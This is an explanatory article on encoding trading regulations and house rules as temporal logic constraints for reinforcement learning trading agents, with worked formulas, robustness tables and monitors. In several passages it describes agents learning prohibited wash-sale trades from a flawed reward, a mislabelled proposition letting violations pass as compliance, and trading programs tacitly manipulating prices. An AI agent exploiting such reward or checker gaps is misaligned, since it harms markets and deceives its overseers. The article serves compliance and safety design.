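# Temporal logic constraints for financial rules in reinforcement learning trading agents

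## Trading agents and the rules on their orders

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. A reinforcement learning trading agent decides when to buy and sell securities, and its score is usually profit, perhaps with a deduction for risk. The score does not account for the law unless somebody designs it to, so if a forbidden sequence of orders makes money in the simulator, training will push the agent towards it.

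Temporal logic is a branch of logic for statements about what happens over time, such as "after a sale at a loss, no purchase for 30 days". Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 to reason about running programs. It suits trading because many trading rules depend on where an order falls in a sequence of events, so an order that is harmless one day can be a breach on another. A developer can write such a rule as a formula and use it to constrain the agent while it learns. Few experiments so far combine temporal logic, reinforcement learning and a real financial rule. Most of the methods come from robotics and software verification, and their use in trading is still largely an extrapolation.

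### The agent's decision problem

At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as recent prices, the time of day, and the shares and cash it holds. It then takes an action, which in the simplest version is to buy a fixed lot, sell a fixed lot, or wait. The market moves, and the agent receives a reward, for instance the change in the value of its cash and shares after fees. An episode is one run from start to finish, which could be a single trading day or a year of historical prices. The policy is the function the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In most current work it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that earned more than expected.

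The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

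J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Trading rules fit this assumption poorly because they can depend on past trades. If the state contains only today's prices and holdings, an agent that sold at a loss twelve days ago can face the same state as one that has not traded for a year. A policy must then treat the two alike, although only the first has a reason not to buy.

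A faulty reward can also train the agent to break a rule. Say the agent paid $100 for a share that now trades at $90, the tax rate is 30%, and the designer wants the agent to maximise profit after tax. Selling the share realises a $10 loss, which saves $3 in tax if there are gains to offset. Buying it back a minute later restores the position. If the simulator credits the $3 but omits the tax rule against selling and quickly rebuying, the agent will learn to do this after every dip.

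### Orders, fills and the order book

The agent sends orders to the market. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. A market order trades at once at the best prices available. A fill is the execution of all or part of an order. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in an order book, which ranks them by price and, at the same price, usually by time of arrival. A cancellation withdraws whatever part of an order has not yet filled.

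If an order book has 200 shares for sale at $50.00 and another 500 at $50.02, a market order to buy 400 fills half at each price, for an average of $50.01. A limit order to buy 400 at $50.00 fills only 200, and the other 200 stay in the book until someone sells at that price or the agent cancels the order.

The agent controls its orders but not its fills. This matters for any rule about purchases, because a limit order that complied when the agent sent it may fill a week later, after a sale at a loss has changed what the agent is allowed to buy. A checker therefore needs the trace, the time-ordered record of states, orders and fills. Other traders also watch the order book, so an order can move the price even if it never fills.

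### Six rules

Under the US wash-sale rule, section 1091 of the Internal Revenue Code, a taxpayer who sells stock or securities at a loss cannot deduct the loss if they acquire "substantially identical" ones within 30 days before or after the sale. The window is 61 calendar days, including the day of the sale. In the official text, the *Internal Revenue Code* on govinfo (the US government's publishing site), a contract or option to buy counts as an acquisition, even if it settles in cash. A parallel provision covers losses on closing a short sale (a sale of borrowed shares). Dealers are exempt for losses in the ordinary course of their business. Congress last amended the section in 2002. The Government Publishing Office authenticated this text in February 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Internal Revenue Code*, a copy from a later release, has the same 30-day limits and dealer exception.

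The taxpayer usually gets the deduction later. Suppose someone buys 100 shares at $50, sells them at $40 for a loss of $1,000, and ten days later buys 100 again at $42. The deduction falls away for now. But the tax cost of the new shares becomes the old $50 plus the $2 between the sale price and the repurchase price, which is $52. If those shares later fetch $60, the taxable gain is $8 a share instead of $18, and the missing $1,000 has come back. (There are exceptions. When the repurchase happens inside an individual retirement account, the Internal Revenue Service's position since 2008 is that the tax cost does not rise, so the loss is gone.)

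Section 1091 attaches a tax cost to certain trades but does not forbid them. A firm that wants its agent to protect deductions can turn the section into a house rule, a limit that a firm sets for itself and that is often stricter than the law. The simplest version is "no repurchase within 30 days of a sale at a loss", and the period in which it restricts buying is the repurchase window. This version omits purchases made before the sale, which the statute also covers. An agent that adds to a position on 1 March and sells an older lot at a loss on 10 March has triggered section 1091 without repurchasing anything. The statute also applies to the taxpayer, who may have other accounts that the agent cannot see.

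In a wash trade, the same person is on both sides, so ownership does not change while other traders see volume. This is different from a wash sale, despite the similar name. Section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits wash trades when their purpose is to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. For futures, section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act also prohibits them, but confusingly calls them "wash sales". Two orders from one firm can also meet in the book by accident, which traders call a self-trade. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, does not ban every self-trade, but its Rule 5210 requires firms to have procedures to review for, and prevent, a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. Self-trades between unrelated strategies are generally considered genuine.

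Spoofing exploits the visibility of the order book. A trader who wants to sell posts large buy orders, other traders read them as demand and raise their bids, and the trader sells to them and withdraws the buy orders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a ban on spoofing to the Commodity Exchange Act, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This intent is hard to establish from cancellations alone, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices move.

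China's bar on same-day resale is far easier to check. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges do not let investors sell a security before its purchase has settled, except for certain exempt products. An investor who buys A-shares, the renminbi-traded shares of mainland companies, on Monday cannot sell them until Tuesday, but can still sell shares bought on earlier days. An agent can compute exactly how many shares it may still sell by subtracting the number it has sold that day from the number it held at the opening.

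Rule 204 of Regulation SHO, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires action when sold shares are not delivered, whereas the other rules restrict action. US trades have settled one business day after the trade since May 2024. If a clearing member (a firm that settles trades with the clearing house) has not delivered by then, it must buy or borrow the missing shares by the opening of the next settlement day, which is Wednesday morning for a short sale on Monday. If the failure comes from a long sale (a sale of shares the seller owns) or from genuine market making, the deadline is two settlement days later, on Friday morning. A firm that misses its deadline may not sell that security short again without first borrowing it or arranging to borrow it, until the firm has closed out the failure and the purchase has settled. Blocking orders cannot satisfy a rule like this, because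 someone has to obtain the shares in time and they may not be available.

Firms set most participation caps and price limits themselves. A participation cap keeps the agent's share of market volume under some fraction, so that its buying does not drive up the price. If the cap is 10% and 40,000 shares traded in the last five minutes, 3,000 of them bought by the agent, it may buy x more as long as (3,000 + x) / (40,000 + x) ≤ 0.10, which allows 1,111 shares. The closest US rule, SEC Rule 10b-18, is a safe harbour rather than a cap. It protects companies from some manipulation claims when they buy back their own shares, if they stay within 25% of average daily volume and meet other conditions. Exchanges also set price limits, such as 10% a day either side of the previous close for most main-board shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and firms commonly set tighter ones.

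### Who must check orders before they reach the market

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 makes brokers and dealers with market access responsible for checking orders. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), a preprint that promotes a system for checking orders by automated proof, sets out the main requirements. The broker-dealer must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and must reject orders outside appropriate price or size parameters as erroneous. These controls must be under its "direct and exclusive control". The rule also covers regulatory requirements that a firm must satisfy before entering an order.

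Rashie concludes from the words about control that a probabilistic filter, such as a second language model that vets the first, cannot comply because it might let a bad order through. That conclusion seems too strong. The phrase concerns who holds the controls, and the rule's general standard is that they be "reasonably designed", which is less than a guarantee. The practical case for a fixed check is still strong, because a limit on order size is simple arithmetic and there is little reason to leave it to a model that is right 99.9% of the time. Rashie's example of an institutional limit is a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital.

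The European Union's counterpart is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages a firm may send to a venue. Firms must also be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and must run automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation. A firm can check an order's price and size when sending it, but can usually detect manipulation only from a pattern of orders.

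The first kind of check is a gate, a fixed test that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. Because a gate doesn't look ahead, it can approve an order that later leaves the agent unable to satisfy all its rules. Suppose an agent holds 100 older shares and buys 100 more on 1 March. No sale at a loss has occurred, so the gate lets the order through. On 10 March the price drops below what the agent paid for either lot, and a house rule on losses requires it to halve the position. Selling now triggers the wash-sale rule, and holding on breaks the house rule. The 1 March purchase created this conflict, although it broke no rule at the time.

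### How far trading agents are in use

By late 2026 financial firms used AI agents widely, but seldom let them trade on their own authority. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and executed. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact steps such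 as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. The results describe only the firms that took part.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Some of the uses were related to trading.

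In these surveys, "agent" also includes systems built on language models that draft text or look up data, and none of the figures separates out policies trained with reinforcement learning to place orders. The figures indicate how much authority firms give to software, but not how many learned trading policies are running.

Supervisors expect that authority to grow. In June 2026 Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned central bankers in *Agents of change* to prepare for further surprises from AI. She said firms were using autonomous AI in trading mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (remarks quoted at length in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). She thought it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for every action, and the Bank was considering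 switches that could halt trading across a whole market. Hong Kong's regulator similarly wants controls in proportion to an application's authority and potential impact, without requiring human approval of each action. If both are right, much of the checking will have to be automatic.

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting ones. Groups raise a problem that the six rules do not cover. In a Wharton School simulation that 凤凰网 describes, trading programs that never communicated still ended up manipulating prices just by responding to one another's moves. A firm that checks a formula against its own agent's trace would probably miss this, because each order could be lawful on its own.

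Concern about profit as the sole objective predates the current agents. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) considered trading algorithms that output tradeable orders. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), one of his two themes was that an unconstrained profit-maximising function could lead to collusion or destabilising behaviour. Hall returned to AI agents in November 2026. According to Legal 500, he stressed that firms should make sure their agents comply with existing regulations, and did not call for new ones.

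## Writing a trading rule as a temporal logic formula

A temporal logic formula is a true-or-false statement about a trace. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements about one step, such as "the agent buys". The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), and → (if–then) combine them within a step, and temporal operators relate a step to earlier or later ones. Once a developer has written a trading rule this way, a program can check it against any trace. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the propositions stand for.

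### Operators on a finite trace

Pnueli's original linear temporal logic describes runs that never end, whereas a trading episode is finite. De Giacomo and Vardi study the version for finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It needs only atomic propositions, "not", "and", and the operators next (X) and until (U). The other operators are abbreviations. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. A formula is true of a trace if it is true at step 0.

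| Operator | True at step i when |
| --- | --- |
| X φ (next) | there is a step i+1 and φ is true there |
| N φ (weak next) | φ is true at step i+1, or i is the last step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ at every step from i to j−1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at some step from i to the last |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at every step from i to the last |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is |
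| φ R ψ (release) | ψ is true from i up to and including the first step where φ is true, or to the end if φ never is |
| Y φ (before) | there is a step i−1 and φ is true there |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ was true at some step k ≤ i, and φ at every step after k up to i |
| O φ (once) | φ is true at some step from 0 to i |
| H φ (historically) | φ is true at every step from 0 to i |

The two versions of next differ only at the end of the trace, but this can change whether a formula is true. Take the rule "no purchase in the step after a sale at a loss", written G(SellAtLoss → X ¬Buy). If the agent sells at a loss on the last step, there is no next step, so under strong next X ¬Buy is false and the whole formula is false, although the agent bought nothing. Weak next avoids this because it is true whenever there is no next step.

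Notation for the strong and weak next operators varies. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, marks the two as strong and weak. In *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023), a plain X is weak, whereas De Giacomo and Vardi's plain next is strong. A developer who copies a formula from one tool to another can change its truth value on some traces without noticing.

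Some formulas also change meaning on a finite trace. Let Flat mean that the agent holds no shares. On an infinite trace, G F Flat requires the agent to return to zero shares infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it only requires the agent to be flat at the last step, because nothing comes after that step. F G Flat reduces to the same requirement. A designer who wants the agent to be flat at the end of every day has to include that condition in the formula, as in G(DayEnd → Flat).

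Trading rules usually need time bounds. G[0,30] φ requires φ at every step from now to 30 steps ahead, F[0,30] φ requires it at one or more of those steps, and O[0,30] φ requires it at one or more steps from 30 steps ago to now. When the bounds count steps, they are only shorthand. For example, G[0,2] ¬Buy stands for ¬Buy ∧ N(¬Buy ∧ N ¬Buy). When they measure time, the formula belongs to metric temporal logic, and each event in the trace has a timestamp. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which timestamps may repeat but never decrease, so several orders can share one date.

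De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues show in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that future operators can express every property that past operators can, though sometimes only with much longer formulas. Their example is "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand", which is H(TakeBus → Y(¬TakeBus S BuyTicket)) with past operators and about twice as long without them. In the worst case, the best known translation makes the formula triple-exponentially larger.

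### Robustness, or how far a trace is from a breach

A trace that stays one share under a limit and a trace that stays 10,000 shares under it both satisfy the limit. Signal temporal logic, which works on numerical traces, can tell them apart. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use it to control simulated robots and cars. They start from comparisons of the form f(s) ≥ c, where f(s) is a quantity computed from the state and c is a threshold. The robustness of such a comparison is f(s) − c. For larger formulas:

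- ¬φ has the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two values, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- G φ has the smallest value of φ over the remaining steps, and F φ the largest. With a time bound, only the steps inside the window count.

A positive result means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative one that it violates it, and the size is roughly the margin.

A house rule might require an agent holding 400 shares or more to get down to 300 or fewer within two steps. If h is the number of shares held, the rule is G(h ≥ 400 → F[0,2] h ≤ 300). "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so the robustness at each step is the larger of 400 − h at that step and the largest value of 300 − h over that step and the next two.

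| Step | h | 400 − h | Best 300 − h in the window | Larger of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 450 | −50 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 480 | −80 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 320 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 280 | 120 | 20 | 120 |

The outer G takes the smallest entry in the last column, so the trace has robustness −20. The agent went over 400 shares at step 1 and was still 20 shares too high two steps later. Had it held 290 shares at step 3, the robustness would have been 10.

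The robustness of conditions joined by "and" is the smallest of their values, regardless of units, so it can be misleading when a formula mixes different quantities. In one task from Kapoor and colleagues, an agent balances a pole on a cart, keeping the cart within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The robustness can never exceed 0.1, however upright the pole is. A formula that combines a limit of 500 shares with a price band of 50 cents has the same problem unless the designer rescales the two.

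Yes-or-no facts such as Buy pose another problem because they have no natural margin. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) let every proposition take a value between 0 and 1, and define the value of ¬φ as one minus that of φ. For Buy, the value could be the probability that the policy assigns to buying.

### The repurchase window

The forward half of the house rule on repurchases is short:

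G(SellAtLoss → G[0,30] ¬Buy)

Sulc (2026), in *Modal Logical Neural Networks for Financial AI*, uses essentially this formula for a simulated trading agent, with a window from the current step to 30 steps ahead. Suppose each step is one calendar day, and the agent sells at a loss on day 10 and buys on day 40. The trigger is true on day 10 and the inner G covers days 10 to 40, so buying on day 40 makes the formula false, but buying on day 41 would not.

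The backward half concerns purchases in the 30 days before the sale. The obvious formula, G(SellAtLoss → ¬O[0,30] Buy), is too strict because it stops the agent from selling at a loss anything it bought in the past 30 days. For example, an agent that buys 100 shares on 1 March, sells the same 100 at a loss on 10 March and does nothing else violates the formula, even though it has replaced nothing.

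The legislative history supports leaving out the original purchase. Rev. Rul. 56-602, a 1956 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling reproduced by Tax Notes, traces the rule to the Revenue Act of 1921. According to the ruling, Congress consistently referred to a "new acquisition", "repurchasing" and "buying back". None of these terms describes the original purchase of the shares being sold.

To leave that purchase out, the formula has to distinguish one purchase from another, which a bare proposition like Buy cannot do. Metric first-order temporal logic can, because it adds variables and the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) uses a version of it for finite, timestamped traces. Let ℓ and m stand for lots, where a lot is the shares from one purchase:

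G ∀ℓ (SellAtLoss(ℓ) → ¬∃m (m ≠ ℓ ∧ Held(m) ∧ O[0,30] Buy(m)))

When the agent sells lot ℓ at a loss, it must not hold any other lot that it bought in the past 30 days. The formula now permits the sale on 10 March. But if the agent had sold an older lot at a loss that day while keeping the shares bought on 1 March, the formula would be false, as it should be. (Held(m) is a design choice. It ignores recent purchases that the agent has already sold again, and a cautious firm might drop it.)

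Accounting for the lots matters more here than using a past operator. Forbidding purchases in the 30 days before a loss sale rules out the same pairs of trades as forbidding loss sales in the 30 days after a purchase, so G(Buy → G[0,30] ¬SellAtLoss) is equivalent to the first attempt and just as wrong.

The forward half of the formula also needs to distinguish between lots of shares. If the trace has daily steps and the agent buys 100 shares in the morning and sells them at a loss that afternoon, Buy and SellAtLoss are true at the same step. G[0,30] ¬Buy then fails, even though the agent hasn't bought the shares back. Starting the window at 1 would fix this, but it would also allow an agent to sell at a loss in the morning and buy the shares back that afternoon.

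### Resale, self-trades, failed deliveries and volume

Other rules fit patterns from earlier work on legal obligations, which Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. A punctual obligation, G(β → α), requires the duty α as soon as the trigger β occurs. A maintenance obligation, G(β → δ R α), requires α to hold until a deadline δ. An achievement obligation, G(β → α R ¬δ), requires α at least once before the deadline.

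China's ban on same-day resale looks like a maintenance obligation: G(Buy → DayEnd R ¬Sell). DayEnd has to be the last step of the trading day, because the release operator (R) still forbids selling at the step where DayEnd holds. If DayEnd were the first step of the next day, an agent that bought on Monday could not sell at Tuesday's opening either.

Even then the formula is too strict, since it also blocks the sale of older shares. It works better to compare the number of shares sold so far that day, s, with the opening holding, h₀, which gives the rule G(s ≤ h₀). If the agent has sold 250 of its 300 opening shares, the robustness is 50, which is the number it may still sell. The atoms of this formula are comparisons between computed numbers. *LeanLTL* describes a logic that allows such comparisons by replacing propositions with formulas from an underlying theory such as arithmetic.

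The formula for self-trades could be G ¬SelfTrade, but the firm learns of a self-trade only after the exchange has matched the two orders. The firm can instead check G(b < a) beforehand, where b is its highest open buy price and a is its lowest open sell price in the same security. This formula is stricter than necessary. Suppose one desk has a sell order at $50.02 and the agent wants to buy 200 shares at up to $50.02, while other traders are offering 500 at $50.00. The agent's order would fill entirely against the $50.00 orders, yet the formula rules it out. FINRA's rule is about patterns of self-trades, so a firm could instead cap their number over, say, 20 days, but it would have to choose the cap itself. Neither the price formula nor the cap captures the ban on wash trades, which depends on the purpose of the trades.

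For failed deliveries the basic formula is G(Fail → F[0,k] CloseOut), but one close-out can satisfy it for several failures. If the firm fails to deliver two different securities on Monday and buys in only one of them, CloseOut is true and the formula still holds. Variables solve this as well. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives a policy that requires a bank to report any transaction over $2,000 within three time units. The same variable t appears in the transaction and in the report, so a report on one transaction does not count for another.

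A fixed k is also a poor match for Rule 204, whose deadlines depend on settlement days and on the kind of sale. The achievement pattern copes better, with x for a particular failure:

G ∀x (Fail(x) → CloseOut(x) R ¬Deadline(x))

Missing the deadline also restricts short sales, and this restriction can be written in the same form as another policy from the bank example. Under that policy, a customer who makes a large transaction may not make another until the bank has reported the first. The policy uses weak until because it does not require the bank ever to make the report. The Rule 204 restriction is then G ∀x (Missed(x) → (¬UnborrowedShort(x) W Settled(x))), where UnborrowedShort(x) means a short sale of the same security without borrowing it or arranging to.

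Neufeld and colleagues call a duty that arises from breaking another duty "contrary-to-duty". The developer should keep the formulas for the two duties separate. If the agent misses the deadline, the close-out formula stays false for the rest of the trace. A formula that joined the two with "and" would also stay false, so the agent would gain nothing by obeying the second restriction.

A participation cap has to be written with computed quantities. If v is the volume the agent bought in the last five minutes and V is the total volume traded in that time, a 10% cap is G(v ≤ 0.10V). *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) gives a comparable formula for MonPoly, a tool that checks event logs. The formula limits each user to five withdrawal peaks in 31 days, where a peak is at least twice the user's average over those days.

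In the earlier example, with 3,000 shares out of 40,000, the robustness is 0.10 × 40,000 − 3,000 = 1,000. The agent may buy up to 1,111 more shares because each share it buys also adds to V and so lowers the robustness by only 0.9.

The agent can also breach this formula by doing nothing. Suppose 20,000 of those 40,000 shares changed hands between other traders almost five minutes ago. When those trades drop out of the window, V falls to 20,000 and the agent's share rises from 7.5% to 15%. If the firm only wants to limit buying, it should write G(Buy → v ≤ 0.10V), counting the proposed purchase in both v and V.

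### When a finite trace can show a breach

Any violation of a safety property can be seen in a finite trace. Once the agent has bought on day 40, nothing it does later can make the repurchase formula true. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, define safety using prefixes, the initial stretches of a trace. A safety property holds if every prefix satisfies some finite-trace condition, while what they call a guarantee property needs only one prefix that does.

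A finite trace can also show that the agent has missed a deadline, so strictly speaking, deadlines are safety properties too. They are worth treating separately because an agent can obey a prohibition by waiting but must act to meet a deadline. It may be unable to meet the deadline, for instance if nobody will sell or lend it the missing shares.

An unbounded "eventually" is different because no finite trace can prove a breach. Amara and colleagues use the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A checker that declares a breach after an unanswered request could be wrong, since the grant may still come. One that declares success after a grant could also be wrong, since the next request may go unanswered. Adding "within 5 time units" makes a breach detectable. Likewise, under the unbounded formula G(Fail → F CloseOut), a firm could go three years after a failure without closing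 out, and the trace would still not prove a breach.

They also give a test that depends only on how a formula is written. A checker can detect every violation if each until without a time bound is under an odd number of negations. Since G φ is ¬(true U ¬φ), the rule G(Fail → F CloseOut) becomes ¬(true U (Fail ∧ ¬(true U CloseOut))). The inner until is under two negations, so the formula fails the test. If F has a time bound, only the outer until counts, and the formula passes because that until is under one negation.

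Because a training episode ends, even an unbounded "eventually" is either true or false on its trace. This is why De Giacomo and Vardi think "liveness", the usual name for such properties, is not fully appropriate on finite traces. But the result depends on where the designer ends the episode. If episodes last 20 days, "eventually" means "by day 20", and no rulebook contains that deadline.

| Rule | Formula | Class |
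| --- | --- | --- |
| No repurchase after a loss sale | G(SellAtLoss → G[0,30] ¬Buy) | safety |
| No other recent lot at a loss sale | the formula with lots ℓ and m | safety |
| No same-day resale | G(s ≤ h₀) | safety |
| No self-trade | G(b < a) | safety |
| Close out a failed delivery | G(Fail → F[0,k] CloseOut) | deadline |
| No unborrowed short sale after a missed close-out | G(Missed → (¬UnborrowedShort W Settled)) | safety |
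| Participation cap | G(Buy → v ≤ 0.10V) | safety |
| Price limit | G(Order → low ≤ price ≤ high) | safety |

None of these rules contains an unbounded "eventually", which makes them easier to enforce. Spoofing is not in the table because its definition depends on the trader's intent, which propositions about orders and fills do not capture.

### Days, fills and other accounts

The 30 in G[0,30] counts steps, so the length of the window depends on how often the agent decides. The window lasts half an hour if the agent decides once a minute, and about six weeks if it decides once per trading day. Thirty calendar days usually contain around 21 US trading days, or about 8,190 one-minute steps. Because holidays change these counts, the developer should use timestamps.

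The timestamp should be the calendar date, because a window measured in hours can end too early. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) converts the time limits in its data-protection example into hours, so 15 days becomes 360 hours. The same conversion would make the repurchase window 720 hours. If the agent sells at 10:00 on 10 March and buys at 15:00 on 9 April, 725 hours have passed, so the purchase would fall outside that window. But 9 April is the thirtieth day after the sale, so section 1091 still applies.

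An episode shorter than the window cannot enforce the full restriction. After a loss sale on day 15 of a 20-day episode, the formula restricts the agent for only five more days, and the next episode starts with no record of the sale. The agent therefore learns that a loss sale near the end of an episode has little consequence. The printed traces in Sulc's simulation have nine actions each, so a single loss sale rules out buying for the rest of the run, and the agent never reaches the end of the window. Longer episodes would help, as would starting some episodes with a window already open.

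If Buy means that the agent sends a buy order, the formula does not cover a limit order that was already waiting and fills after the loss sale. Defining Buy as a filled buy order covers this purchase, but the agent cannot stop it once the order has filled. One remedy is to add a second formula, G(SellAtLoss → ¬OpenBuyOrder), which requires the agent to cancel its waiting buy orders before it sells at a loss.

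Partial fills raise a separate problem because a formula is either true or false. If an agent sells 300 shares at a loss, the formula gives the same result whether the agent buys back 100 or all 300. Under the Treasury regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), when a taxpayer has bought fewer shares than they sold, each purchased share is matched with one sold share, in order of acquisition, and only the matched shares lose their deduction. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), the same regulation adds that a purchase that has already caused one loss to be disallowed does not count against any other. A firm can ignore these details if it only wants a cautious house rule, but to find the exact tax cost it needs a running count of unmatched shares, and most of that calculation happens outside the logic.

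Purchases in the taxpayer's other accounts are harder to check because they may never appear in the trace. Suppose one of those accounts automatically reinvests dividends and buys two shares of the same stock a week after the agent sells at a loss. The agent's trace satisfies the formula, even though a trace of all the taxpayer's trades would violate it. Changing the formula can't fix this, so the firm has to add the other account's trades to the trace or accept that its check covers less than the law does.

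### Legal judgement inside the propositions

"Substantially identical" has no general numerical test. An agent that sells one S&P 500 fund at a loss and buys another company's S&P 500 fund the next day has bought something with almost the same returns, and tax advisers differ on whether that counts. The logic can accommodate either answer through a predicate Same(x, y):

G ∀x (SellAtLoss(x) → G[0,30] ¬∃y (Same(x, y) ∧ Buy(y)))

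But somebody has to fill in the value of Same for every pair of securities the agent may trade, including options. The legal question is now in a lookup table, which may get less scrutiny than the formula.

SellAtLoss has to compare the sale price with the shares' tax cost, which can differ from their purchase price. In the earlier example, shares bought back at $42 had a tax cost of $52 because of the disallowed loss. If the agent later sells them at $50, it makes $8 a share in cash but has a tax loss of $2 a share, which a label based on the purchase price would miss.

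A label computed per order can also fail. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 70-231*, a taxpayer sold three blocks of the same stock, the first at a loss and the others at a gain, and acquired 250 shares within 30 days after selling the first. The taxpayer could not deduct the loss on the first block of 100 shares or use it to reduce the gains on the other two. If an agent sold all three blocks in one order at an overall profit, the label would show no loss unless it was computed for each lot.

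In reinforcement learning, a labelling function takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns the propositions that are true there. Any guarantee about a formula depends on that function being correct, and some of its errors are hard to see. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a conditional formula is true of every trace in which its trigger never occurs. If a bug keeps SellAtLoss false, the agent can therefore sell and rebuy after every dip, and the checker will report full compliance.

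## Tracking the rule in the agent's state

A policy that sees only current prices and holdings cannot distinguish an agent that sold at a loss twelve days ago from one that has not traded for a year, so it cannot follow the repurchase rule without giving up profit. Suppose buying 100 shares now would earn $50 on average. Always buying breaks the rule after the recent sale, while always waiting gives up that $50 after the year without trades. Randomising does not solve the problem, because a policy that buys with probability 0.4 still breaks the rule 40% of the time after the sale and gives up $30 on average after the year without trades.

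One remedy is to give the policy a record of the last 30 days. If each day can have a purchase, a loss sale or neither, there are 3³⁰ possible records, or about 206 trillion. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, call this approach intractable for formulas that span many steps. But to know whether it may buy, the agent only needs the number of days left in the repurchase window, which is between 0 and 30.

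### From the formula to a monitor

A monitor keeps track of that number. It is a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the propositions true at that step. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that every finite-trace formula has an equivalent automaton. The automaton ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.

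To build one by hand, ask after each step what the formula still requires of the rest of the trace. For G(SellAtLoss → G[0,30] ¬Buy), with one step per calendar day, there are three kinds of state:

- **Idle (0).** No window is open, so the rest of the trace only has to satisfy the original formula.
- **Countdown (30 to 1).** After a loss sale, the next 30 days must also contain no purchase. Each day without one lowers the count by 1, until the monitor is idle again.
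- **Violation.** If the agent buys while the count is above 0, or on the same day as a loss sale, the monitor enters this state and stays there.

Another loss sale during the countdown resets the count to 30. A single count is enough because the newer window always ends later than the older one. Every state except violation is accepting, since a trace that stops during a window contains no forbidden purchase.

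| Day | Event | Count before | Count after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | loss sale | 0 | 30 |
| 11 | none | 30 | 29 |
| 25 | loss sale | 16 | 30 |
| 26 | none | 30 | 29 |
| 41 | purchase | 15 | violation |

By day 41 the window from the sale on day 10 has closed, but the one from day 25 runs until day 55.

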